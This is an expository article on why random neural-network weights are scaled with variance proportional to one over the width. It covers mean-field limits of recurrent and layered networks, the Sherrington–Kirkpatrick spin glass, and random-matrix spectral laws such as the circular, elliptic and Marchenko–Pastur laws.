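# Large-N limits of neural networks with weight variance scaled as one over the width

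## Wide networks, random weights and what a large-N limit is

An artificial neural network is a function, or a system of differential equations, built from many copies of a simple unit, the neuron. The width of the network, N, is the number of neurons in a layer or in one interconnected population. Wide networks have too many weights to analyse individually, so theorists study how networks behave as N grows without bound. They usually start from random weights with mean zero and variance proportional to 1/N. Theoretical neuroscience and deep learning both use this convention, for related reasons, and much of what theorists know about large networks depends on it.

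### The two model networks

A neuron receives numbers $x_1, \dots, x_N$, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j x_j + b.$$

The weighted sum $h$ is the neuron's preactivation, and the constant $b$ is its bias. The neuron's output, or activation, is $\phi(h)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Two common choices are the hyperbolic tangent, which is close to $h$ for small inputs and levels off at plus or minus one, and the rectifier (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of layers would reduce to multiplication by a single matrix.

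In a layered network, signals travel in one direction. The activations of layer $\ell-1$ are the inputs of layer $\ell$:

$$h_i^{\ell} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} W_{ij}^{\ell}\, x_j^{\ell-1} + b_i^{\ell}, \qquad x_i^{\ell} = \phi(h_i^{\ell}).$$

Amari, Karakida and Oizumi (2018), in *Statistical Neurodynamics of Deep Networks*, give the usual random version. The weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, and the biases have a variance $\sigma_b^2$ that does not depend on the width. If layers differ in width, the N in the weight variance is the fan-in, the number of inputs to each neuron.

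A recurrent network has a single population of N neurons, each of which feeds the others, and its state changes in time:

$$\frac{dh_i}{dt} = -h_i + \sum_{j=1}^{N} J_{ij}\,\phi(h_j).$$

In the biological interpretation, $h_i$ is the membrane potential of neuron $i$ and $\phi(h_i)$ is its firing rate. The term $-h_i$ makes the potential decay to zero when no input arrives. *Optimal sequence memory in driven random networks* (2016) uses this form with an added noise term, and gives the couplings $J_{ij}$ mean zero and variance $g^2/N$. The gain $g$ sets the coupling strength and does not change with $N$. In *Path Integral Approach to Random Neural Networks* (2018), Crisanti and Sompolinsky instead use couplings with variance $1/N$ and neurons with output $\phi(g h_i)$. The two versions are the same model, since multiplying every $h_i$ in the second by $g$ gives the first.

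The coupling from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ is independent of the coupling from $i$ to $j$. Crisanti and Sompolinsky note that if the two were equal, the equations would describe a descent on an energy function and the network would always come to rest. Independent couplings have no such energy function, so the network may also oscillate or behave chaotically.

### Weights drawn once and then held fixed

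Theorists draw the weights at random once, before the network runs, and then keep them fixed. Physicists call such variables quenched. Noise, by contrast, takes a new random value at every moment. A recurrent network with quenched weights and no noise is deterministic, so the same weights and starting state always give the same trajectory.

Theorists treat the weights as random because there are so many of them. A recurrent network of 1,000 neurons has about a million, and nobody can work out its behaviour as a function of a million parameters. Samuelides and Cessac, in *Random Recurrent Neural Networks Dynamics*, note that the weights could instead share a few values, but that this would hide the effect of their variability. A random model keeps the variability and describes it with the parameters of a probability distribution, often only a mean and a variance.

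For many quantities, nearly all draws of the weights give almost the same value when the network is large, so a result about a typical draw applies to nearly all of them. Moynot and Samuelides (2002), in *Large deviations and mean-field theory for asymmetric random recurrent neural networks*, studied a discrete-time recurrent network with a small amount of noise. They proved that the average over all neurons of any bounded, continuous function of a neuron's trajectory converges, as N grows, to the same number for almost every realisation of the weights, starting states and noise.

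The exact shape of the weight distribution matters little too. Moynot and Samuelides proved their result for any weights whose distribution, suitably scaled with N, has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. For example, weights that equal $\pm g/\sqrt{N}$ with equal probability lead to the same limit as Gaussian weights of variance $g^2/N$. The theorem also covers networks in which a random fraction of the connections is missing, provided the mean and variance keep the same scaling.

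Independence between the weights is a more serious assumption, because a learning rule adjusts many weights in response to the same signals and so makes them dependent. Samuelides and Cessac thought that no mean-field method they knew could handle networks with correlated weights, such as those that learning produces. Deep learning theory avoids part of this difficulty by drawing the weights at random only at the start and then tracking how training changes them.

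### Two theorems and a notation for size

Large-N limits rely mainly on two results from probability theory. The first is the law of large numbers, by which the average of N independent terms with a common distribution approaches a constant, their mean, as N grows. For example, the average of 10,000 rolls of a die is typically within 0.02 of 3.5.

The central limit theorem concerns a sum of $N$ terms whose mean is zero. Positive and negative terms largely cancel, so the sum grows only as $\sqrt{N}$, and its distribution approaches a Gaussian. If a coin scores plus one for heads and minus one for tails, the total is typically about 100 away from zero after 10,000 tosses and about 1,000 away after a million.

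Both kinds of quantity occur in a wide network. The average squared activation of a layer,

$$A^{\ell} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (x_i^{\ell})^2,$$

is an average over neurons, and Amari, Karakida and Oizumi use the law of large numbers to replace it by a fixed number. An average of this sort, which becomes a definite number or function as N grows and helps to describe the whole network, is an order parameter. The preactivation of a single neuron, on the other hand, is a sum of N terms with random signs. It stays random from neuron to neuron even when N is very large, and only its distribution becomes predictable.

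In a layered network with fresh random weights, the theorems are straightforward to apply because each layer's weights are independent of the activations that arrive at it. A recurrent network is harder. The same couplings act at every moment, so after a short time each $\phi(h_j)$ depends on all the couplings, and the terms of the sum are no longer independent. Geman and Hwang (1982), in *A Chaos Hypothesis for Some Large Systems of Random Equations*, adapted an idea from Boltzmann, who had assumed that the velocities of gas molecules are independent. The method is to assume that the neurons are independent, work out what the two theorems would then imply, and treat the answer as a conjecture to prove. (The "chaos" in the title means this statistical near-independence, not chaotic dynamics, in which small differences between starting states grow.) In the linear systems they studied, the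 conjectures were correct, although some were hard to prove, and they relied on computer simulations to convince themselves that a proof was worth attempting.

Many arguments about width involve keeping track of powers of $N$, so a shorthand helps. A vector has entries "of order $N^a$" if their typical size (root mean square) is proportional to $N^a$. A weight with variance $1/N$ is of order $N^{-1/2}$, so at a width of 10,000 it is typically about 0.01. Activations that neither grow nor shrink with the width are of order $N^0$, or order one. The shorthand describes individual entries. The vector's Euclidean length is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, so a layer of 10,000 activations of typical size one has length 100.

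### What the limit is for, and why one has to choose it

Real networks have finite width, but the infinite-width limit is useful because it is simpler than any of them and often a good approximation to them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares the limit to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for an infinite number of particles but which also describes real gas in a finite container.

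How large N has to be depends on the network and on the question. An early simulation suggests that it can be quite small. Geman (1982), in *Almost Sure Stable Oscillations in a Large System of Randomly Coupled Equations*, studied two interacting populations of n neurons each, with random weights divided by n. The weights had non-zero means and standard deviations more than half as large as those means, so they varied considerably. In the limit, the system is described by two deterministic equations, one for each population, which predict a steady oscillation for Geman's choice of means. In a typical experiment with fewer than seven neurons per population, all activity settled to a constant. With seven, the network oscillated, but not in the predicted way. With 80, the simulated oscillation of the population averages was virtually indistinguishable from the prediction. This is one example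 with an especially simple limit, so it does not give a general rule for how wide a network must be.

"Let N go to infinity" is also an incomplete instruction. One must say how the weights shrink along the way, and different rules lead to different limits. Geman and Hwang showed this with a small linear system. Take a matrix $W$ of independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and let each of N unknowns equal one plus a weighted sum of all the unknowns:

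$$x_i = 1 + c_N \sum_{j=1}^{N} W_{ij}\, x_j.$$

With $c_N = 1/N$, the effective weights have variance $\sigma^2/N^2$. The sum vanishes as N grows and every $x_i$ tends to one, so the random weights have no effect in the limit. With $c_N = 1/\sqrt{N}$, the effective weights have variance $\sigma^2/N$ and the sum does not vanish. Any fixed, finite set of the $x_i$ then converges to independent Gaussian variables with mean one and variance $\sigma^2/(1-\sigma^2)$, which is 0.25 for $\sigma^2 = 0.2$. Geman and Hwang proved this for $\sigma^2 < 1/4$, but thought the condition stricter than necessary because simulations agreed with the formula at $\sigma^2 = 1/3$. The variance in the formula becomes infinite at $\sigma^2 = 1$.

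The choice also matters when a network is trained. Simon and colleagues describe two infinite-width limits that differ in how fast the final layer's weights shrink as the width $N$ grows. If they shrink as $1/\sqrt{N}$, training changes the output but barely changes the hidden activations. If they shrink as $1/N$ and the learning rates are suitable, training changes both.

A large-N limit also normally keeps the network's depth, its inputs, and the length of time or number of training steps fixed. For instance, Moynot and Samuelides proved their theorems over a bounded time interval. Sending a second quantity to infinity can give strange results. Amari, Karakida and Oizumi let both the width and the number of layers grow, and found that the distance between any two distinct signals tends to the same constant. A continuous curve of inputs would then have to become a set of separate, equally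 spaced points, which is impossible in a network of finite width and depth. They expect finite-size effects, which the theory leaves out, to explain this discrepancy.

### Two meanings of "mean-field"

In physics, a mean-field theory replaces the separate influences of many particles on one particle with a single collective influence. In neural network research, the term has two main meanings. Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) replaces N coupled neurons with one typical neuron driven by random noise, whose statistics must match the activity the neuron itself produces. The weights in the original network are of order $N^{-1/2}$, and in the classical models they never change. The mean-field limit of training instead describes how the distribution of the neurons' weights changes during learning, in networks whose output is an average over hidden neurons with a prefactor of $1/N$. Some authors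 use "mean-field" more loosely, including Simon and colleagues, who apply it both to infinite-width behaviour in general and to the particular shallow networks whose output has the factor $1/N$.

### Where the convention came from

Amari (1972), in *Characteristics of Random Nets of Analog Neuron-Like Elements*, derived equations for the overall state of a random network from two statistical parameters, and Moynot and Samuelides credit him with starting the mean-field theory of random recurrent networks. Amari and co-workers later proved many convergence results, but they assumed weights with a variance of order $1/N^2$. In 1982 Geman observed that with zero-mean weights this makes the input to each neuron vanish, and that a variance of order $1/N$ is the natural choice for an interesting limit. He conjectured that the neurons then behave as independent Gaussian processes. He and Hwang had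 a proof for linear networks, but the nonlinear case remained open. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers (1988), in *Chaos in random neural networks*, used statistical physics to study the nonlinear case and predicted that the network becomes chaotic at a critical value of the gain. *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network* (2024) still calls their model prototypic. Moynot and Samuelides proved the mean-field equations for noisy networks in discrete time in 2002. Machine learning arrived at the same scaling separately, as a practical rule for choosing initial weights. Simon and colleagues trace the rule that initial weights should shrink as one over the square root of the width, which gives a variance of order $1/N$, to *Efficient Backprop* (1998), in which Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues collected and explained tricks for training networks well. In 2016 Poole and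 colleagues connected the two lines of work by applying the statistical approach that Amari had helped to found to deep layered networks with random weights.

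## Why the variance must fall as one over the width

The scaling rule comes from the size of a single sum. Take one neuron with N inputs and no bias, and let its weights be independent with mean zero and variance $g^2 N^{-a}$, where the exponent $a$ is still open. Squaring the preactivation gives $N^2$ products:

$$h^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} w_j w_k\, x_j x_k.$$

Now average over the weights while holding the inputs fixed. When $j$ and $k$ differ, $w_j w_k$ averages to zero, because the two weights are independent and each has mean zero. Only the N products with $j = k$ remain, and the variance of the preactivation is

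$$\mathrm{Var}(h) = g^2 N^{-a} \sum_{j=1}^{N} x_j^2 = g^2 N^{1-a} A, \qquad A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} x_j^2.$$

Here $A$ is the mean squared activation, which is of order one if the activations are. The standard deviation of $h$ is therefore $g\sqrt{A}\,N^{(1-a)/2}$. As $N$ grows, it increases without bound if $a$ is less than one and shrinks to zero if $a$ is greater than one. Only $a = 1$ gives a finite, nonzero limit, where the variance is $g^2 A$.

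This variance measures how much the preactivation differs from neuron to neuron. All the neurons in a layer have the same inputs, but each has its own weights, so the standard deviation of the preactivations across a wide layer is close to $g\sqrt{A}$. This holds however the inputs depend on one another, as long as they do not depend on the weights. In a recurrent network they do depend on the weights, but Moynot and Samuelides proved that the formula still holds in the limit for their noisy discrete-time model. The variance of a neuron's potential at time $t$ tends to $J^2 q(t-1) + \tau^2 + \sigma^2$, where $J$ plays the role of $g$, $q(t-1)$ is the mean squared activation one step earlier, and $\tau^2$ and $\sigma^2$ are the variances of the random biases and the noise.

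### Three scalings and a tanh neuron

Suppose that $g = 1$ and the mean squared activation is 0.25, so that a typical activation has size 0.5. Three choices of weight variance then give the following preactivations.

| Weight variance | Standard deviation of $h$, N = 100 | Standard deviation of $h$, N = 10,000 | State of a tanh neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | 5 | 50 | saturated |
| $1/N$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | moderately nonlinear |
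| $1/N^2$ | 0.05 | 0.005 | nearly linear, almost silent |

The hyperbolic tangent bends when its input is around one in size, so the neuron's behavior depends on the size of its preactivation. With unit-variance weights and a width of 100, about 69% of neurons have a preactivation beyond plus or minus 2, where the output is already within 0.04 of its limit. At a width of 10,000, the share is about 97%. The output of such a neuron depends almost entirely on the sign of its input. The curve is also almost flat there, so a small change in the weights barely alters the output, which is a problem for gradient-based training.

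With variance $1/N^2$, the signal shrinks instead. The hyperbolic tangent of 0.05 differs from 0.05 by less than 0.1%, so the layer is almost linear. At a width of 10,000, a second layer of the same kind would reduce the typical signal by another factor of 100, from 0.005 to 0.00005.

With variance $1/N$, a preactivation one standard deviation from zero gives an output of 0.46 instead of 0.5, and one at two standard deviations gives 0.76 instead of 1. The nonlinearity has a clear effect, but the neuron still responds to changes in its input. This is true at both widths.

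Machine learning textbooks make the same calculation. In LibreTexts' *Weight initialization*, a neuron has 1,000 inputs, half equal to one and half to zero, and its weights and bias all have variance one. Its weighted sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{501}$, or about 22.4. Reducing the weight variance to 1/1,000 without changing the bias lowers this to $\sqrt{1.5}$, or about 1.2.

### What stays the same as the network grows

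With variance $1/N$, the size of the input to a neuron no longer depends on the size of the network. In a recurrent network, the input also determines how fast a neuron's state changes. In *Building Intuition for Dynamical Mean-Field Theory*, a tutorial for biophysicists, Blumenthal (2025) says the reason for the scaling is that it keeps each variable's rate of change of order one.

If the weights are Gaussian and independent of the inputs, the preactivation $h$ is exactly Gaussian at any width, since a weighted sum of independent Gaussians is Gaussian. For other weight distributions, it becomes Gaussian as $N$ grows, provided no small group of inputs dominates the sum. If a single input were of order $\sqrt{N}$ and all the others were zero, $A$ would still be of order one, but $h$ would have a distribution of the same shape as a single weight's.

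In the limit, only the mean and variance of the weights matter. Crisanti and Sompolinsky state the condition for this, which is that the higher moments of the weights must not grow too fast with N. Counting powers of N shows why. For independent zero-mean weights, the average fourth power of the preactivation is

$$\mathbb{E}[h^4] = 3\,\mathrm{Var}(h)^2 + \sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\mathbb{E}[w_j^4] - 3\,\mathbb{E}[w_j^2]^2\right) x_j^4.$$

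The first term is the value for a Gaussian and is of order one. Only the second term depends on the shape of the weight distribution. It is a sum of N terms, each of order $1/N^2$, so it is of order $1/N$. For example, if every weight is $\pm 1/\sqrt{N}$ and all the inputs have the same size, the ratio of $\mathbb{E}[h^4]$ to the squared variance is $3 - 2/N$. At a width of 100, this ratio is 2.98, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

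It is less clear how far this helps with real brains. Mato, Rigatuso and Torroba (2025) use Gaussian weights with variance proportional to $1/N$ to get a well-defined limit in *Statistics of correlations in nonlinear recurrent neural networks*, but they call the distribution biologically unrealistic. They note that real synaptic strengths are log-normal (their logarithms are Gaussian) and significantly correlated. The log-normal shape is probably the smaller difficulty. A log-normal variable has a finite variance, so the central limit theorem still applies to a single sum, although the log-normal's tails are too heavy for Moynot and Samuelides' theorem. Correlations between weights undermine the derivation, because the products with $j \neq k$ no longer average to zero.

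Weights with infinite variance must be scaled by a different power of $N$. In *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), the typical size of a weight is $g/N^{1/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ describes how heavy the tails are. In the Gaussian case, $\alpha = 2$, this is the usual $g/\sqrt{N}$.

### Weak single connections

Keeping the total stable makes each connection weaker as the network grows. One input contributes a term $w_j x_j$ of order $N^{-1/2}$ to the sum. In the example above, at a width of 10,000, one connection typically contributes 0.005 to a preactivation of typical size 0.5. Removing it would change the input to the neuron by about 1%, and at a width of a million by about 0.1%. Blumenthal points out that one can generally drop a variable's coupling to itself for this reason, because it is a single term of order $N^{-1/2}$.

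The weakness of single connections may be a drawback for a network meant to find useful features in data. Neal (2022), in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, considers networks whose output weights have prior variance proportional to $1/N$. As the number of hidden neurons $N$ grows, every output weight goes to zero, and the hidden neurons are "individually of no importance". If the weights instead have a heavy-tailed prior with the matching scaling, some output weights stay large in the limit, so a single hidden neuron can have a significant effect.

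Weak connections can have a strong joint effect if their contributions have the same sign. In a recurrent network, a neuron can influence itself through any one of about $N$ other neurons. The outgoing and returning connections are both of order $N^{-1/2}$, so each of these loops has a strength of order $1/N$. If all the couplings are independent, the loops have random signs and add up to only about $N^{-1/2}$, which vanishes in the limit. In Blumenthal's model, however, the coupling from $i$ to $j$ is always minus the coupling from $j$ to $i$. The product of the two is then never positive, so the loops add up to a feedback of order one, and each variable responds to its own past.

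### A nonzero average weight

Contributions also line up when the weights have a nonzero mean. Let each weight have mean $m$, and let $M$ be the average activation. The mean of the preactivation is then

$$\mathbb{E}[h] = m\sum_{j=1}^{N} x_j = N m M.$$

The contributions from a nonzero mean weight $m$ do not cancel, so their sum grows as $N$ rather than $\sqrt{N}$. To keep the sum finite, $m$ must be of order $1/N$. It is usually written $m = J_0/N$ and contributes $J_0 M$ to the input, where $M$ is the average activity. *From Chaos to Synchrony in Recurrent Excitatory–Inhibitory Networks with Target-Specific Inhibition* (Martorell, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) uses this scaling, with weights of mean $J_0/N$ and variance $J^2/N$.

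The mean weight is therefore much smaller than the random variation around it. With $J_0 = J = 1$ and N = 10,000, the mean is 0.0001 and the standard deviation is 0.01, a hundred times larger. A sample of a few dozen weights would be too small to detect the mean. Yet the mean and the random variation have comparable effects on a neuron's input. If the average activation is 0.3 and the mean squared activation is 0.25, the mean weight shifts the input to every neuron by 0.3, while the random part varies from neuron to neuron with a standard deviation of 0.5.

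If the mean were instead $J_0/\sqrt{N}$, the same order as the standard deviation, the shift would grow as $\sqrt{N}$, from 3 at a width of 100 to 30 at a width of 10,000. This growth would continue unless excitatory and inhibitory inputs cancelled, as they do in what neuroscientists call balanced networks. If the mean is $J_0/N$ but the variance is of order $1/N^2$, only the mean has an effect in the limit, and every neuron in a population receives the same input.

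Inhibition can cancel the mean input but not the variance. In one version of the model of Martorell and colleagues, N excitatory and N inhibitory neurons are connected to one another, and the inhibitory weights are negative on average and $r$ times as strong as the excitatory ones. Each population then behaves like a single population with mean coupling $(1-r)J_0$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{1+r^2}\,J$. At $r = 1$ the mean is zero, but the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of the excitatory inputs alone, because changing the sign of a weight does not change its square and each neuron has 2N inputs instead of N.

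A nonzero mean weight has no effect if the average activation is zero, which is possible with a symmetric function such as the hyperbolic tangent. But Martorell and colleagues found that when excitation is strong enough relative to inhibition, a large enough $J_0$ makes this state unstable, and the population settles into persistent activity or oscillates as a whole.

### The same scaling in a spin glass

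Physicists had met the same problem in the theory of magnets. A spin glass is a disordered magnetic material in which some pairs of atoms favour pointing the same way and others favour pointing in opposite ways. In the model that Sherrington and Kirkpatrick introduced in *Solvable model of a spin-glass* (1975), each of N spins $\sigma_i$ is plus or minus one, and every spin interacts with every other. Panchenko (2014), in *Introduction to the SK model*, writes the total interaction as

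$$H_N(\sigma) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{i<j} g_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j,$$

where the $g_{ij}$ are independent with mean zero and variance one. The effective couplings $g_{ij}/\sqrt{N}$ therefore have variance $1/N$. (Physicists usually put a minus sign in front and call the result the energy, so that the favoured configurations have low energy.) Couplings with a nonzero mean follow the same rule as in a neural network: the lecture slides *Spin Glasses* write them as $J_0/N$ plus $J/\sqrt{N}$ times a random number.

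The factor of $1/\sqrt{N}$ makes the energy proportional to the number of spins, as in ordinary materials. Without this factor, the influence of all the other spins on spin $i$ is $\sum_j g_{ij}\sigma_j$, which is the same kind of sum as a preactivation and is of order $\sqrt{N}$. In a favourable configuration, most spins align with the influence on them and each contributes an energy of order $\sqrt{N}$ in magnitude, so the total is of order $N^{3/2}$. Dividing by $\sqrt{N}$ makes the total of order $N$.

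This argument applies only to favourable configurations. For a configuration chosen at random, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and $H_N$ is only of order $\sqrt{N}$, typically about 70 for 10,000 spins. The maximum over all $2^N$ configurations is much larger. If one treats their values as $2^N$ Gaussian numbers with standard deviation $\sqrt{N/2}$, a standard bound puts the average maximum at no more than $\sqrt{\ln 2}\,N$, or about $0.83N$. According to Panchenko, the exact limit is about $0.7633N$, which is about 7,600 for 10,000 spins.

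Panchenko also describes the model as a problem about people, which shows how weak each interaction is. Suppose 10,000 people like or dislike one another at random, and someone divides them into two groups, trying to keep friends together and enemies apart. In a random division, a person shares a group with about 2,500 people they dislike. In the best division, the average is still 2,462. The best division depends on a slight bias spread over a very large number of pairs.

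The reason for making the energy of order N is clearer at a positive temperature, where the probability of a configuration is proportional to $\exp(\beta H_N)$ and $\beta$ is one over the temperature. *Statistical mechanics of mean-field disordered systems* (2023) explains the normalisation as a balance between two exponentials. When $H_N$ is of order N, the weight of the favoured configurations can be comparable to the number of configurations, $2^N$. With fixed-variance couplings, the exponent would be of order $N^{3/2}$, and the best few configurations would dominate at any fixed temperature, as if the temperature were zero. With couplings of variance $1/N^2$, the exponent would be at most of order $\sqrt{N}$, and the favoured configurations would be too heavily outnumbered to matter, as if the temperature were infinite. These two failures resemble those of the saturated and the nearly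 linear neuron.

Panchenko reports a proof by Carmona and Hu that the limiting maximum is again the same for any couplings with mean zero and variance one, including random signs. *A simple invariance theorem* shows that a weaker condition is enough for the limiting free energy, a related quantity at positive temperature, to be the same.

### The exponent and the gain

The derivation fixes the power of $N$ but not the constant $g$, which is a free parameter like the temperature of a spin glass. Weight variances of $0.5/N$, $1/N$ and $2/N$ all give finite limits, but the limits differ, and the networks may behave quite differently.

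A wrong exponent is equivalent to a gain that drifts with the width. Weights of variance $g^2N^{-a}$ are the same as weights of variance $g_{\text{eff}}^2/N$ with

$$g_{\text{eff}} = g\,N^{(1-a)/2}.$$

With $g = 1$ and unit-variance weights ($a = 0$), the effective gain is 10 at a width of 100 and 100 at a width of 10,000. With variance $1/N^2$ ($a = 2$), it is 0.1 and 0.01. If the network's behaviour changes at some critical effective gain, then for any $g$, a sufficiently wide network will be above that gain when $a < 1$ and below it when $a > 1$. The transition stays at a fixed value of $g$ only when $a = 1$.

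Simulations by Doyon, Quoy and colleagues, in *Destabilization and Route to Chaos in Neural Networks with Random Connectivity*, show how well this scaling works at modest sizes. Their neurons update in discrete time, and each has K inputs from randomly chosen neurons, with weights of variance $J^2/K$. The dynamics depend on the product $gJ$, where $g$ is the slope of the neuron's response at zero. In an infinitely large, fully connected network, theory predicts that the silent state becomes unstable and chaos begins at $gJ = 1$. Doyon and colleagues simulated networks of 128, 256 and 512 neurons with K between 4 and 32, averaging over 30 networks in each case. The silent state became unstable at a value of $gJ$ between 0.95 and 0.98 in every case. Chaos began later, at 1.34 to 1.45 with 128 neurons and 1.23 to 1.26 with 512, so this threshold was still approaching its limit. Neither threshold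 depended much on K. Without the normalisation, the first threshold would have varied widely with K, since at $g = 1$ the critical standard deviation of a single weight is about 0.48 for K = 4 and 0.17 for K = 32.

The exponent matters because nonlinear functions such as the hyperbolic tangent have a fixed scale. The hyperbolic tangent bends at inputs of about one, whatever the width. A rectifier has no such scale, since doubling its input doubles its output. In a layered network of rectifiers without biases, changing the variance of the initial weights therefore only multiplies the output by a constant. Rescaling the output could in principle undo a wrong exponent, but in practice the constant may be enormous. With unit-variance weights, each hidden layer of width $N = 10{,}000$ multiplies the typical signal by about $\sqrt{N/2}$, or 71, and ten such layers multiply it by about $3 \times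 10^{18}$.

The argument is also weaker for the last layer, because no later neuron has to respond to its output. The final weights can therefore also shrink as $1/N$, as in one of the two limits Simon and colleagues describe.

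## The spectrum of the weight matrix at this scale

The weights of a layer or a recurrent network form a matrix $W$, and its singular values and eigenvalues summarise its effect on a signal. When the weight variance is $g^2/N$, both sets of values approach fixed distributions as $N$ grows, with edges that depend on the gain $g$ but not on the width $N$.

### What the two kinds of number measure

Let a signal be a vector $x$ of $N$ activations, which the matrix $W$ maps to $Wx$. $W$ maps the sphere of signals of length one to an ellipsoid, and its singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes (Bordenave and Chafaï, 2011, *Around the circular law*). The largest singular value is therefore the greatest factor by which $W$ can lengthen a signal.

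An eigenvector of $W$ is a signal $v$ that $W$ only rescales, so that $Wv = \lambda v$ for some number $\lambda$, called the eigenvalue. Applying $W$ $t$ times multiplies $v$ by $\lambda^t$. The eigenvalues of a real matrix may be complex, and a complex pair describes a signal that rotates in a plane while it grows or shrinks. The spectral radius is the largest modulus $|\lambda|$ of any eigenvalue, and it determines whether signals eventually grow or die out.

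A matrix's eigenvalues and singular values can differ greatly. Bordenave and Chafaï give the example of an N × N matrix with ones just above the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which moves every entry of a signal up one place and discards the first. All but one of its singular values equal one, so applying it once usually changes a signal's length very little. But all its eigenvalues are zero, because applying it N times turns every signal into zero.

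### The limit laws

Suppose first that the entries of a square matrix are independent, with mean zero and variance $g^2/N$. By the circular law, the eigenvalues spread evenly over a disc of radius $g$ in the complex plane. The share with modulus below $r$ is $r^2/g^2$, so half of them lie farther than $0.71g$ from the centre.

A symmetric matrix, with $W_{ij} = W_{ji}$, has only real eigenvalues. Their distribution follows the semicircle law, with density

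$$\frac{1}{2\pi g^2}\sqrt{4g^2 - x^2}, \qquad -2g \le x \le 2g.$$

Wigner proved a version of this law in 1955. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) traces such matrices to nuclear physics, where they modeled reactions between heavy atoms. The edge is at $2g$ instead of $g$ because the entries are paired. The mean squared eigenvalue of any square matrix is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}W_{ji}$. In the symmetric case, every term is a square and the total is close to $g^2$. A semicircular distribution on $[-R, R]$ has mean square $R^2/4$, so $R = 2g$. With independent entries, the terms have random signs and the sum is close to zero, which is possible because the square of a complex number can be negative.

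Between these cases, let each pair of opposite entries $W_{ij}$ and $W_{ji}$ have correlation $\rho$. The eigenvalues then evenly fill an ellipse with half-width $g(1+\rho)$ along the real axis and half-height $g(1-\rho)$ along the imaginary axis. Sommers, Crisanti, Sompolinsky and Stein obtained this elliptic law in 1988, according to *Spectral properties of Random Matrices* (2026). *The Elliptic Law* (Nguyen and O'Rourke, 2012) proved it for $\rho$ strictly between $-1$ and 1. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the ellipse flattens into the interval from $-2g$ to $2g$. At $\rho = -1$, each coupling is minus the opposite one, as in Blumenthal's model, and all the eigenvalues lie on the imaginary axis.

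The singular values of a matrix with independent entries follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. For a square matrix, they lie between 0 and $2g$ with density $\frac{1}{\pi g^2}\sqrt{4g^2 - s^2}$. The law also covers a layer with N inputs and a different number M of outputs, which has no eigenvalues because its matrix is not square. If M is at most N, let $y = M/N$. The squared singular values, divided by $g^2$, then have density

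$$\frac{\sqrt{(b-x)(x-a)}}{2\pi y x}, \qquad a = (1-\sqrt{y})^2, \quad b = (1+\sqrt{y})^2.$$

The edges follow from a result that Rudelson and Vershynin (2010), in *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices*, describe for general rectangular matrices. With weight variance $g^2/N$, the singular values lie between

$$g\left|1-\sqrt{M/N}\right| \quad\text{and}\quad g\left(1+\sqrt{M/N}\right),$$

whichever of M and N is larger. A layer that reduces the width to a quarter has singular values between $0.5g$ and $1.5g$, and it also maps three quarters of the input directions to zero, since M outputs cannot preserve more than M directions. A layer that quadruples the width has singular values between $g$ and $3g$. A square layer is the least favourable for preserving information, because its singular values extend down to zero and it nearly erases some directions.

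All these edges would grow with the width if the weights did not shrink. Entries of fixed variance $g^2$ form the matrix $\sqrt{N}\,W$, whose eigenvalues and singular values are $\sqrt{N}$ times those of $W$. The circular law's disc would then have radius $g\sqrt{N}$, which is the effective gain of such weights. Bordenave and Chafaï explain the exponent with the law of large numbers. The squared singular values of $W$ add up to the sum of its squared entries. The $N^2$ entries have mean square $g^2/N$, so the total is about $g^2N$, and the $N$ squared singular values average about $g^2$.

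### Three sizes of one matrix

The Frobenius norm, the largest singular value and the spectral radius are all reasonable measures of this matrix's size. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a square matrix with independent entries, $N = 1{,}000$ and $g = 1$, it is about $\sqrt{1{,}000}$, far above the other two.

| Measure of size | Variance $1/N$ | Variance 1 | Signal it describes |
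|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 31.6 | 1,000 | typical, after division by $\sqrt{N}$ |
| Largest singular value | 2 | 63.2 | worst case, one application |
| Spectral radius | 1 | 31.6 | many applications |

A typical signal, meaning one that does not depend on the weights, has components of about equal size along the axes of the ellipsoid. The matrix therefore multiplies its length by the root mean square of the singular values, which is the Frobenius norm divided by $\sqrt{N}$. For the matrix in the table this factor is $31.6/31.6 = 1$. With Gaussian weights, the actual factor is typically within about 2% of this value. In general the factor is $g$, in agreement with the single-neuron calculation.

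In the large-width limit, the largest singular value is 2, so the worst-case signal, chosen with knowledge of the weights, doubles in length. This limit is already accurate at a width of 1,000. For Gaussian entries at that width, the largest singular value has less than a 1.4% chance of exceeding 2.1, by a bound in Rudelson and Vershynin's survey.

When $g = 1$, applying the same matrix $m$ times lengthens a signal by a factor of at most about $m+1$ (Tao, 2010, *Outliers in the spectrum of iid matrices with bounded rank perturbations*). Ten applications therefore lengthen a signal at most about 11 times, not the 1,024 times that repeated doubling would give, because the output of the worst-case signal is no longer the worst-case input. For other gains the bound is $(m+1)g^m$, and $g^m$ dominates for large $m$. At $g = 0.9$, some signals grow by 80% in the first application, but after a hundred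 applications every signal is less than 0.3% of its original length.

Bordenave and Chafaï take the gap between 2 and 1 as a sign that the matrix is far from normal. A normal matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, and its singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. Symmetric matrices are normal, so their worst-case factor and spectral radius are both $2g$. When the eigenvectors are not perpendicular, a short signal can be the sum of long components that nearly cancel. Applying the matrix once multiplies these components by different factors, so they cancel less exactly and the signal can grow even if every component shrinks.

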